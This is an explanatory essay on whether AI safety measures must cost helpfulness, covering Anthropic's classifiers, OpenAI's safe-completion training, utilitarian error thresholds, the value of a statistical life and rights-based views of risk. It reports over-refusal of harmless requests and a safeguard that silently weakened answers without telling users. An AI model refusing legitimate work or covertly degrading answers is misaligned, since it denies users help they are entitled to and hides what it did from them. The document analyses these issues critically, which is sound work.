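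Anthropic's filters are a good example of improving an inefficient safety measure. The first classifiers increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads each question together with its answer, which made misuse harder but added another 50% to the computing required. The company reduced the computing needed by splitting the work into two stages. A probe that reuses calculations the model has already made screens everything with very little extra computing, then passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more. A false positive at the first stage therefore uses a little more computing instead of causing a refusal.

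Over a month of traffic, the resulting system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses one-fortieth of the compute of the single-stage version. The new system also protects better than the original, so it improves on refusals, compute and protection together, contrary to *Exstill*'s generalisation.

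The improvement took a lot of research, including over 1,700 hours of testing, which a defender of the second premise could count as a cost. But every improvement to anything takes effort, so counting it would make the premise true of everything, not just safety. Users and developers want to know whether a safer system has to be less useful or more expensive to run, and in this case it didn't.

Other improvements involve almost no trade-off. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the refusals in training data into two parts, the statement that the model won't help and the explanation of why. Models that learned only from the explanations refused fewer harmless requests, though with "rare safety compromises". This change to the training data is easy to make. However, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found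 that most models over-refused markedly after safety training, and that models trained with its own method still did so in some settings.

Whether a safety improvement involves a trade-off also depends on which effects are measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones. By those two measures, nothing got worse. The release looks more like a trade-off when computing is included, because OpenAI added its monitoring, which uses a lot of computing, at the same time. Sometimes safety and helpfulness alone are enough to show a trade-off. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

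### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a change in how it trains models to handle risky requests, which is a useful test of whether making a model safer must make it less helpful. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how badly this could work. They asked o3, one of the earlier models, for the electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

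The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. But the formula still allows a trade-off, because a fully helpful answer that slightly broke the rules, with a safety score of 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat the overview.

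To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which version had written each answer. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions.

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
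|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first pair is better evidence about the method, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues treat the two versions in that pair as about equally safe, so on their reading the new one is much more helpful without being less safe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader also found the two versions equally safe and rated the new one about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. On the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

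Some of the gains in the automated grading are less impressive than they look. The grader gave a flat refusal the lowest score for helpfulness, so a model that refused politely and added some safety advice scored higher almost by definition. This probably explains much of the largest gain, more than a full point, which came on malicious prompts. Being more helpful to malicious users also may not be worth much. The human reviewers' preferences are more convincing because they didn't depend on that scale.

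The averages improved without a trade-off, but some results got worse. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal version, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less serious. When they asked GPT-5 the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it withheld the numbers and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. A licensed fireworks technician would have had a full answer from o3, and so is worse off with GPT-5.

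Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the "always" in the second premise. On average, refusal training had left OpenAI's model inside the frontier, and scoring answers differently made it much more helpful without making it less safe.

### Trade-offs as an excuse

Talk of trade-offs can therefore do harm. A company that believes safety always makes a model less useful may accept every needless refusal as necessary for safety, or every unsafe answer as necessary for usefulness, and stop looking for easy fixes. Fable 5's biology safeguards seem at first to support this concern. On August 7, about two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Evidently, releasing the model did not permanently require most of the fallbacks that users had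 put up with in June.

At launch, Anthropic said that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it accepted less precise safeguards in exchange for an earlier release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the practical alternative to sending 5% of requests to Opus 4.8 was sending all of them there, rather than 1%, because Anthropic would otherwise not have released Fable yet. This is a good argument if Anthropic really had no quicker way to narrow the safeguards, which outsiders could not check.

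A developer who cites a trade-off should be able to say which alternatives it tried and how each one made the system worse. Evidence like OpenAI's matched pair of models would show whether the trade-off is real. Without it, users may not be able to tell a real trade-off from a problem the developer neglected to fix.

Trade-offs would still exist, however, if people refused to discuss them. Someone would still set the threshold, and the people it harms would have less chance to object. Another of Fable 5's safeguards came close to being a hidden trade-off of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that it weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The system card disclosed that the safeguard existed, but users couldn't tell when it was affecting their answers.

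After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and explained the original decision in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". The false positive rate didn't measure the loss to users, who couldn't tell whether they had received the model's best answer.

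## How would a utilitarian set the acceptable error rate?

A utilitarian would estimate how bad each kind of error is and what it would take to prevent it, then choose the threshold and safeguards that leave people best off in total. The acceptable error rate is the rate that results from that choice. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the numbers are very hard to obtain.

### The threshold formula

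Suppose a chatbot's filter estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless request, a false positive, and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore better when

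p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the utilitarian's decision threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 50%. With the earlier made-up figures for the Taipei rib-fracture detector, where a missed fracture causes ten days of pain and a false alarm causes one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the detector should sometimes raise an alarm over an X-ray that is probably normal. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

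The costs can be in money, time or pain, but Elkan warns that they must all be measured from the same baseline. If a bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 5 when one defaults, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6. If it counts the lost profit twice, as a gain from lending and again as a penalty for refusing, the threshold rises to 2/7 and the bank lends to people it should turn away. The formula is also easy to misremember. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, gives the threshold for costs of 1 and 5 as 1/5 instead of 1/6.

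*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) illustrates how much the threshold depends on the weight given to each error. It applies the formula to a system that helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of offers or leave it. The researchers gave wrongly keeping a kidney in order a weight of 1 and wrongly taking it out a weight of 0.5, so the system keeps a kidney in order only if it is at least two-thirds likely to belong there. Varying the second weight from 0.1 to 9 moves the threshold from 91% down to 10%, even though the evidence about the kidneys stays the same.

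### Blackstone's ratio

The most famous comparison of how bad two errors are comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". In a trial, a false positive means convicting an innocent person, and a false negative means acquitting a guilty one. If Blackstone meant that a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, so a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure of guilt.

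American courts often quote such ratios but refuse to put a number on "reasonable doubt". Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that two defendants can get different verdicts on identical facts because their juries understood the phrase differently. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, they propose calculating a percentage from each court's ratio and giving it to the jury.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends not only on the standard of proof but also on how well juries tell guilt from innocence and how many defendants are guilty. A 91% threshold therefore does not mean that ten guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted. Suppose 100 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and ten others are each 10% likely. Juries with a 91% threshold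 convict the hundred and acquit the ten. On average, they convict five innocent people and acquit one guilty person, which is nearly the reverse of what Blackstone seems to want. Similarly, a regulator who decides how bad each kind of AI error is has not decided how many of each will occur.

The formula also doesn't show that ten is the right ratio. A ratio of 2 would give a threshold of 67%, and a ratio of 100 would give 99%. Lawyers have argued about the number for so long that *n Guilty Men* calls the dispute "the n controversy". *Punishing the Guilty, Not Punishing the Innocent* argues that the usual accounts of what punishment is for cannot support ten to one, because a system that fails to catch and punish serious offenders also puts innocent people at risk.

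### Comparing two filters

A developer usually can't weigh each request by hand and has to choose one filter for all of them. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each harmful request causes one harm if it gets through. Filter A catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Filter B catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
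|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 0 | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful requests let through | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 9,990 | 49,950 |

Compared with filter A, filter B stops 90 more harms but wrongly blocks 39,960 more requests, or 444 for each extra harm stopped. Compared with no filter, A stops 900 harms and wrongly blocks 9,990 requests, or about 11 for each harm stopped. A utilitarian would therefore use no filter if a harm is less than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, A if it is between 11 and 444 times as bad, and B if it is more than 444 times as bad.

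This is the threshold formula in another form. If B blocks everything A blocks, it also blocks another 40,050 requests, of which 90 are harmful. That is 1 in 445, which is the threshold when allowing a harmful request is 444 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

The answer changes if harmful requests are rarer, although the filters stay the same:

| Harmful requests per million | Extra harms B stops | Extra harmless requests B blocks | Refusals per extra harm stopped |
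|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 39,600 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 39,960 | 444 |
| 100 | 9 | 39,996 | 4,444 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 40,000 | 44,444 |

In the lower rows, a filter would stop fewer harms for B but block about as many harmless requests. So a strict filter can be right for a service that attracts a lot of misuse and wrong for a homework helper, even if both developers care equally about harm.

Real filters can do worse than B. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports a test of several filters, each set to flag at most 5% of safe requests. The best caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best 66.1%. If those rates held for a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the best filter would block up to 64 safe requests for each harmful one it caught. A fixed 5% limit is convenient for comparing filters, but a utilitarian choosing one to use would set the limit according to how bad the errors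 are and how common misuse is.

Standard accuracy scores such as F1 have a similar weakness. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, but ignores how bad each kind of error is. In *Iris Content Guard*'s test, a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 score for requests as the best filter (88.5% against 88.8%), yet caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that one filter had its best F1 score for spotting harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.60. When the researchers scored a whole system's final decisions on both harmful and safe prompts, the best threshold was 0.74. Neither threshold would be right for a developer who thinks that a harm is 50 times as bad as a refusal.

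### When to stop adding safeguards

The general rule for safeguards is to add protection until the burden of adding more equals the harm it would prevent. American courts have used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless.

For example, the Taipei detector missed 148 fractures. Suppose that each time the radiologists reread all the X-rays, they find half of the remaining missed fractures, and that the staff time for one rereading could do as much good elsewhere as preventing 30 misses. The first rereading finds 74 fractures and the second finds 37, so both are worthwhile. A third would find only about 18, so the hospital should stop after two. A utilitarian would therefore accept that this hospital misses 37 of its 579 fractures, or about 6%. The acceptable rate would fall if rereading took less staff time.

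The rule works when each extra unit of protection does less good than the one before. Otherwise, following it can lead people to stop adding protection too early. A lock on one of two doors may prevent no burglaries, so someone who judged the locks one at a time would never buy either. Comparing whole packages of safeguards avoids this problem.

Pre-release testing is another safeguard, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much is enough by comparing the harm of the two possible errors. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. The regulator should then allow the release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start even, reaching that threshold takes at least 915 tests without a failure when an unsafe model would fail one test in 100, and at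 least 92,097 when it would fail one in 10,000. These numbers assume that a safe model would fail half as often, so they are higher than the number of tests needed simply to find any failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes the first number as well within reach of existing practice and the second as out of reach. A regulator facing the rarer kind of failure would need other evidence or would have to withhold the model.

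### The value of a statistical life

Safeguards often cost money and the harms they prevent sometimes include deaths, so a utilitarian needs a way to compare money with deaths prevented. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a public body assigns to preventing one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life or what someone would pay to escape certain death.

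The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains the method. Economists compare wages in more and less dangerous jobs, allow for other differences between the jobs, and estimate how much extra pay workers get for accepting a slightly higher risk of death. The department found 15 such studies that used a census of fatal injuries at work. It set aside six, including two whose results of $22 million and $36 million it thought implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices. The figure has increased since then because prices and incomes have risen.

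The $14.2 million figure is much less precise than it sounds. Two of the nine studies put the value at about $7 million and another at about $13 million. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who choose dangerous work may mind the danger less than other people. The method also fails for large risks. Simple multiplication implies that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, but few people have that much.

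Refusing to put a number on lives can have the same effect as valuing them at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate over valuing lives to 1950, when RAND recommended a military strategy that the US Air Force rejected as too deadly for its crews. RAND's analysts had left crew deaths out of their calculation. Thomas Schelling, an economist at RAND, later proposed deriving the value of a life from people's own choices about small risks.

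Putting a dollar value on lives turns the choice of filter into a question about probability. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a user $1 in lost time. Filter B then costs $444 for each extra harmful request it stops. If death is the only harm considered and a life is valued at $14.2 million, B is worth using when each such request has more than about a 1 in 32,000 chance of killing someone ($14.2 million divided by $444). A safety team may find that probability easier to discuss than whether a harm is 444 times as bad as a refusal.

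### The case for adding up costs and benefits

One attraction of this method is that it counts a stranger's interests equally with a paying customer's. A developer hears every day from users whose harmless requests the filter has blocked, but may never hear from a stranger whom a criminal harmed with the chatbot's help. The Department of Transportation also uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone, whatever their age or income.

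The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper argument, based on people who don't know their own place in society. Suppose someone has to choose a rule for a society of n people and has an equal chance of being any of them. If the rule would give those people levels of well-being u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the chooser's expected well-being is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the average. If the number of people is fixed, the rule with the highest average also has the highest total, so even a selfish chooser in this position would pick the same rule as a utilitarian. In the filter example, the chooser might turn out to be one of the 90 people whom only B protects or one of the 39,960 whose requests only B blocks. The chooser would therefore want B only if the harm were more than 444 times as bad as the refusal.

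Harsanyi's argument seems to rest on a moral assumption, that whoever chooses the rule has an equal chance of being anyone, although Harsanyi thought that equal weights for everyone followed from rational choice alone, as *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains. Critics also question whether a number that describes how someone chooses between gambles measures well-being. The argument is still a good reason to take total well-being seriously, because it starts from the plausible idea that a fair rule should not depend on knowing who will gain from it. It doesn't settle whether real people, who know their position, may object to bearing a risk for others' benefit.

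The practical case for the calculation is that ignoring it leads to avoidable deaths. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 for each year of life it saved, while the median measure for controlling toxins cost $2.8 million. At those prices, the money spent to save one year of life through toxin control could have saved about 147 through medicine. A summary of related work by NCPA, an American think tank, puts seat belts on school buses at $2.8 million per year of life and heart transplants at $158,000.

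The comparison probably exaggerates what society could gain by reallocating money. The cheapest medical measures may already reach nearly everyone who needs them, and money a factory saved on filters would not automatically go to a hospital. But the gap is so large that even a small part of it would matter. An AI company could make the same mistake by spending millions on a rare harm that reporters ask about while neglecting a common one it could prevent cheaply.

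### What the formula leaves open

Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and reasonable people disagree. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at double the adult rate. It returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A utilitarian could defend the higher value because a child who dies usually loses more years of life, or the single value because each death is the loss of one person. Refusals also vary in how much harm they do. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) warns that refusals can do harm in high-risk situations, so a filter's average harm per refusal might hide a few terrible cases, such as refusing to tell a parent what to do about a child who has swallowed pills.

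Leaving a cost out can matter more than getting it slightly wrong. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, January 2026) reported that the EPA would stop calculating the money value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. Unless the EPA accounts for those benefits in some other way, it is repeating RAND's mistake with the aircrews.

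Another open question is whose welfare counts. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that distributing malaria nets prevents the death of a young child for about $7,000, roughly one two-thousandth of the Department of Transportation's figure. A utilitarian who counted everyone in the world equally would find that gap hard to defend. GiveWell also has to use "moral weights" to compare preventing a death with other benefits, because data on each programme's results don't measure how much those results are worth.

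Even within one country, willingness to pay gives rich people more influence because they can pay more. A utilitarian should want to correct for this, since a dollar usually adds more to a poor person's well-being. Revised US guidance for federal agencies included such a correction, but the Trump administration revoked it after little more than two months, according to Viscusi (2025), an economist who criticised it.

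Companies have a narrower version of the same problem. Suppose a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal, but the developer bears only a twentieth of the harm because most victims are strangers who never sue. If the developer bears the full cost of refusals through lost customers, it will treat a harm as only 50 times as bad as a refusal and choose filter A, even though filter B is better for society as a whole. Its arithmetic would be correct, so an outsider would have to check which losses it had counted.

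The formula also assumes that the probabilities are right. Of the requests that a filter gives a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20% should be harmful. Elkan shows how a change in the frequency of harm makes the probabilities wrong. Suppose a developer trains a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, then uses it where only one request in 1,000 is harmful. Even if each kind of request looks the same as it did in training, a request that scores 50% now has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 99% has about a 9% chance. The developer can easily correct this error if they know how common harmful requests are.

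Often nobody knows what share of requests is harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that real decisions almost never involve known probabilities, and that experts' estimates for a new type of component are much less reliable than failure rates from long experience. One sensible response is to try a range of estimates. If between 100 and 1,000 requests per million are harmful, B is the better filter when a harm is more than 4,444 times as bad as a refusal, and A is better when it is less than 444 times as bad. The choice depends on the estimate only between those two values, where it may be worth paying for better data.

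Another response is to leave a margin for error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds any answer that would raise the estimated probability of harm by more than a set amount, which people choose cautiously because the estimate may be wrong. People also decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The paper notes that withholding an answer can itself be risky, so a wider margin is not always safer. Guessed probabilities cause the most trouble when the possible harm is enormous, as with human extinction, because a tiny change in the probability can then reverse the utilitarian's conclusion.

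### Expected results and actual results

Utilitarians also have to decide whether to judge a choice by its likely results or its actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless engineers reinforce it. If they don't reinforce it and the bridge holds, their decision was right judged by its actual result, but few people would accept that.

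Expected results are a better standard than actual results for setting error rates, because the person who sets a threshold can't know which requests will lead to harm. Removing a filter is a bad risk if serious harm is likely, even if none occurs in the following month, and a developer who chose a filter carefully may still see a terrible case. Actual results still matter as evidence. A single harm is weak evidence about whether the threshold was right, but if a developer expected ten harms and a hundred occur, that suggests its probabilities were wrong.

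### Rules and single acts

An act utilitarian judges each act by its own consequences, while a rule utilitarian asks which general rule would have the best consequences if people followed it. For example, a jury might think that convicting a probably innocent man would calm an angry city, but a rule that allowed this would make everyone less safe from the courts. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who expected lawmakers to use such calculations to set a standard for the whole trial system, not juries to use them in each case. Harsanyi moved from act to rule utilitarianism, according to the abstract of a paper in ESHET's conference collection *Development and Underdevelopment in the History of Economic Thought*.

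For a chatbot, it is usually better to judge the rule, because users respond to it. If the system makes an exception for anyone with a convincing story, dishonest users will learn to tell that story, and the exception will do more harm than the first few honest cases suggested. A strict rule also harms some honest users, such as the licensed fireworks technician who can no longer get exact figures from GPT-5. A rule utilitarian would accept that loss if the developer had no affordable way to check who was asking. If checking licences became cheap, the better rule would be to check them and give the technician a full answer.

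## Can total benefit justify imposing risk on individuals?

In a utilitarian calculation, other people's gains can make up for one person's loss. Critics object that the person who loses may receive none of those gains. They have proposed alternatives based on rights, fair exchange and agreement, but most of these don't deal well with the small risks of ordinary life.

### Two test cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, describes a case that counts against expected-value reasoning. Someone has to choose between exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first option and 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the second, so expected-value reasoning favors the first. This reasoning doesn't account for the fact that one person would then face a 90%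 chance of death, while nobody would face more than a 1% chance under the second option.

The totals are so close that anyone who gives even a little weight to fairness could choose the second option. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives a harder version. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10. Hansson thinks a rational person may still spare the repairman, because sending him in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. That would place a heavy burden on the neighbours, about ten of whom would die on average. But the case shows that the calculation leaves out consent. The total is the same whether the repairman volunteers or the manager orders him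 in, and most people would think the difference matters a great deal.

In the second case, one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and the other a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so expected-value reasoning requires the second option. On this view, someone who would accept twice as many expected deaths to avoid the risk of a disaster is making a mistake.

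Utilitarians can reply that following expected values gives the best results in the long run. Over a million choices like this one, always risking the single death would kill about 1,000 people, while always risking the disaster would kill about 500, in ten disasters. Hansson accepts this argument for car safety rules, which cover so many accidents that luck evens out. It fails for a harm such as nuclear war, because no number of good decisions elsewhere could make up for it. The encyclopedia also points out that utilitarianism, broadly understood, doesn't require expected values. A utilitarian could choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which would allow caution about disasters. But they could no longer use the threshold formula, which compares expected costs.

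### A right against risk

Rights-based ethics would protect the repairman directly, but its defenders still have to say how small a risk can be and still infringe a right, a question Robert Nozick raised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick considered a cut-off, so that an action would violate someone's rights if its expected harm to that person reached a fixed value, but that value is hard to set. Defenders of natural rights have traditionally held that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cut-off could hardly be higher than a penny's worth of expected harm.

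If a statistical life is worth $14.2 million, a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of death has an expected cost of about one penny. A rule against imposing any risk with a higher expected cost would forbid a great deal of what people do near one another. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of a Sunday drive for pleasure that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. The expected cost of that risk is $14.20, so the rule would forbid the drive.

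A higher cut-off would allow the drive but creates a problem when a risk is spread over many people. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses McCarthy's example of a man with toxic waste. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. With a cut-off between those two figures, using the pond violates a right but using the river doesn't. Yet the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river, and the chance that the river harms at least one person is over 60%. The utilitarian calculation handles this case better. A popular AI system is more like the river. If it put a one-in-a-million risk on each of a hundred million people, it would harm about a hundred of them.

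Judith Jarvis Thomson argues, and McCarthy agrees, that an action can infringe a right and still be permissible. Suppose someone suddenly needs a drug to survive and takes it from a neighbour who is away on holiday. The drug belonged to the neighbour, so the taker owes compensation, but taking it was permissible because the good it did sufficiently outweighed the burden on the neighbour. McCarthy extends this to risk, arguing that everyone has a right against all risks from other people, however small, but that the smaller the risk, the less good it takes to override the right. On this view, the pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million risk, but in normal circumstances nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

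This differs from a utilitarian comparison of expected burdens and benefits partly because the good has to be greater than the burden, and probably much greater. McCarthy also mentions a possible further condition, that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. Under that condition, a million trivial benefits could not justify one serious burden.

Smith objects that McCarthy's view makes rights too easy to override. On that view, making toast infringes a neighbour's rights because the toaster could start a fire that kills them, yet a wish for toast is enough to override those rights. Smith also thinks the view can't explain what is wrong with very safe Russian roulette. If someone picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet, the chance of killing the victim is 1 in 600,000. With enough revolvers the risk is lower than the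 toaster's, but pointing one at a neighbour and pulling the trigger still seems outrageous. McCarthy attributes this to the player's intention to impose a risk. Smith replies that playing in return for a slice of toast would be just as bad.

Smith proposes asking how much explanation the harm would need. People would look for faulty wiring or a gas leak if the toaster killed the neighbour, but nobody would need to ask how the revolver did. On this test, many AI errors look more like the revolver case. A fracture detector that misses some fractures at its chosen threshold is working as designed, so a miss needs no special explanation. This fits the feeling that developers are responsible for errors they knew would happen. But radiologists also miss faint fractures in normal work, and few people think each miss violates the patient's rights. Smith's test therefore can't separate acceptable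 errors from unacceptable ones unless something else, presumably the benefits, also counts.

### A fair exchange of risks

Nozick listed three policies for a risky action. Society could forbid it, allow it if whoever takes it compensates the people it harms, or allow it if they compensate everyone who faced the risk. Compensating only the victims is cheaper, but it requires identifying them. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen of them fall ill, and nobody can tell which ten would have fallen ill anyway. Harm from AI errors can be just as hard to trace. An applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system usually can't tell whether a human recruiter would have rejected them too. Compensating everyone at risk avoids this problem, but Nozick thought calculating and making all the payments would be enormously expensive.

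The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people exchange risks. Each driver may endanger others and in return accepts the danger they pose. Nozick objected that a child who dies in traffic has received no comparable benefit.

Hansson turns this kind of exchange into a general theory of what may override a person's right not to be put at risk by others. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because that is the utilitarian rule. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, since a stranger's driving does that person no good. Letting people exchange the same risk, as drivers do, is still too narrow, because someone may breathe pollution from a factory whose product they never use, while using the product of another factory that pollutes somebody else's air.

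Hansson therefore allows exposing a person to a risk if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Without the equity requirement, the rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety.

The theory is especially useful for considering people harmed by an AI system they don't use, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal, or a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster who used a chatbot. Under Hansson's rule, the developer can't justify these risks by pointing to its customers' benefits. It has to explain why it is acceptable to put this particular pensioner at risk. The reason could be that she gets a fair share of the benefits from AI in general, perhaps through better medicines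 or fraud detection at her bank.

How demanding Hansson's rule is depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole economy, almost any product would pass, because nearly everyone is better off inside the economy than outside it. If it is a single product, almost nothing would pass, because few non-users benefit. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't settle the question. One reasonable approach is to check whether the same people keep losing. People who bear the errors of hiring, lending and policing systems and get little from any of them have a much stronger complaint than someone who loses from one system and gains from five others.

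Utilitarians can answer part of this by pointing out that if a system's total benefits are greater than its harms, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But utilitarians would approve of the system even if nobody paid, provided the total was still higher. Hansson would approve only if the losers were compensated, which is the practical difference between the two views.

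### Terms that nobody could reject

The contract theories of Harsanyi and Rawls can recommend different rules. Suppose, as in one of the encyclopedia's examples, that a fifth of a society's members will be migrant workers. Under one set of rules, to use made-up numbers, the migrant workers have a well-being of 4 and everyone else has 10. Under a second set, everyone has 6. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, prefers the first set because its expected well-being is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the odds and picks the second set because the worst-off people have 6 instead of 4.

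Rawls's principle was meant for a society's basic institutions, and it is a poor guide to everyday risks. The worst result of crossing a road is death, so someone who looked only at worst results would never cross one. The encyclopedia's objection, which applies to both philosophers, is that people who face real risks know much about who they are, and imagining that they don't doesn't help judge those risks.

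T. M. Scanlon's version, contractualism, doesn't rely on the imagined ignorance. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, summarises it as the view that an action is right if it is allowed by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to different people don't add up. If the choice is between saving Ann's life and preventing other people's headaches, Scanlon would save Ann however many headaches there are. When the strongest complaints on each side are equal, the number of people on each side can break the tie.

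Many people are attracted to the view that preventing one death outweighs sparing any number of people a trivial inconvenience, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless question. But if one misused answer could lead to a death, a developer who followed this view would have to block almost everything. A utilitarian would point out that people accept tiny risks of death for convenience all the time, including on behalf of their own children.

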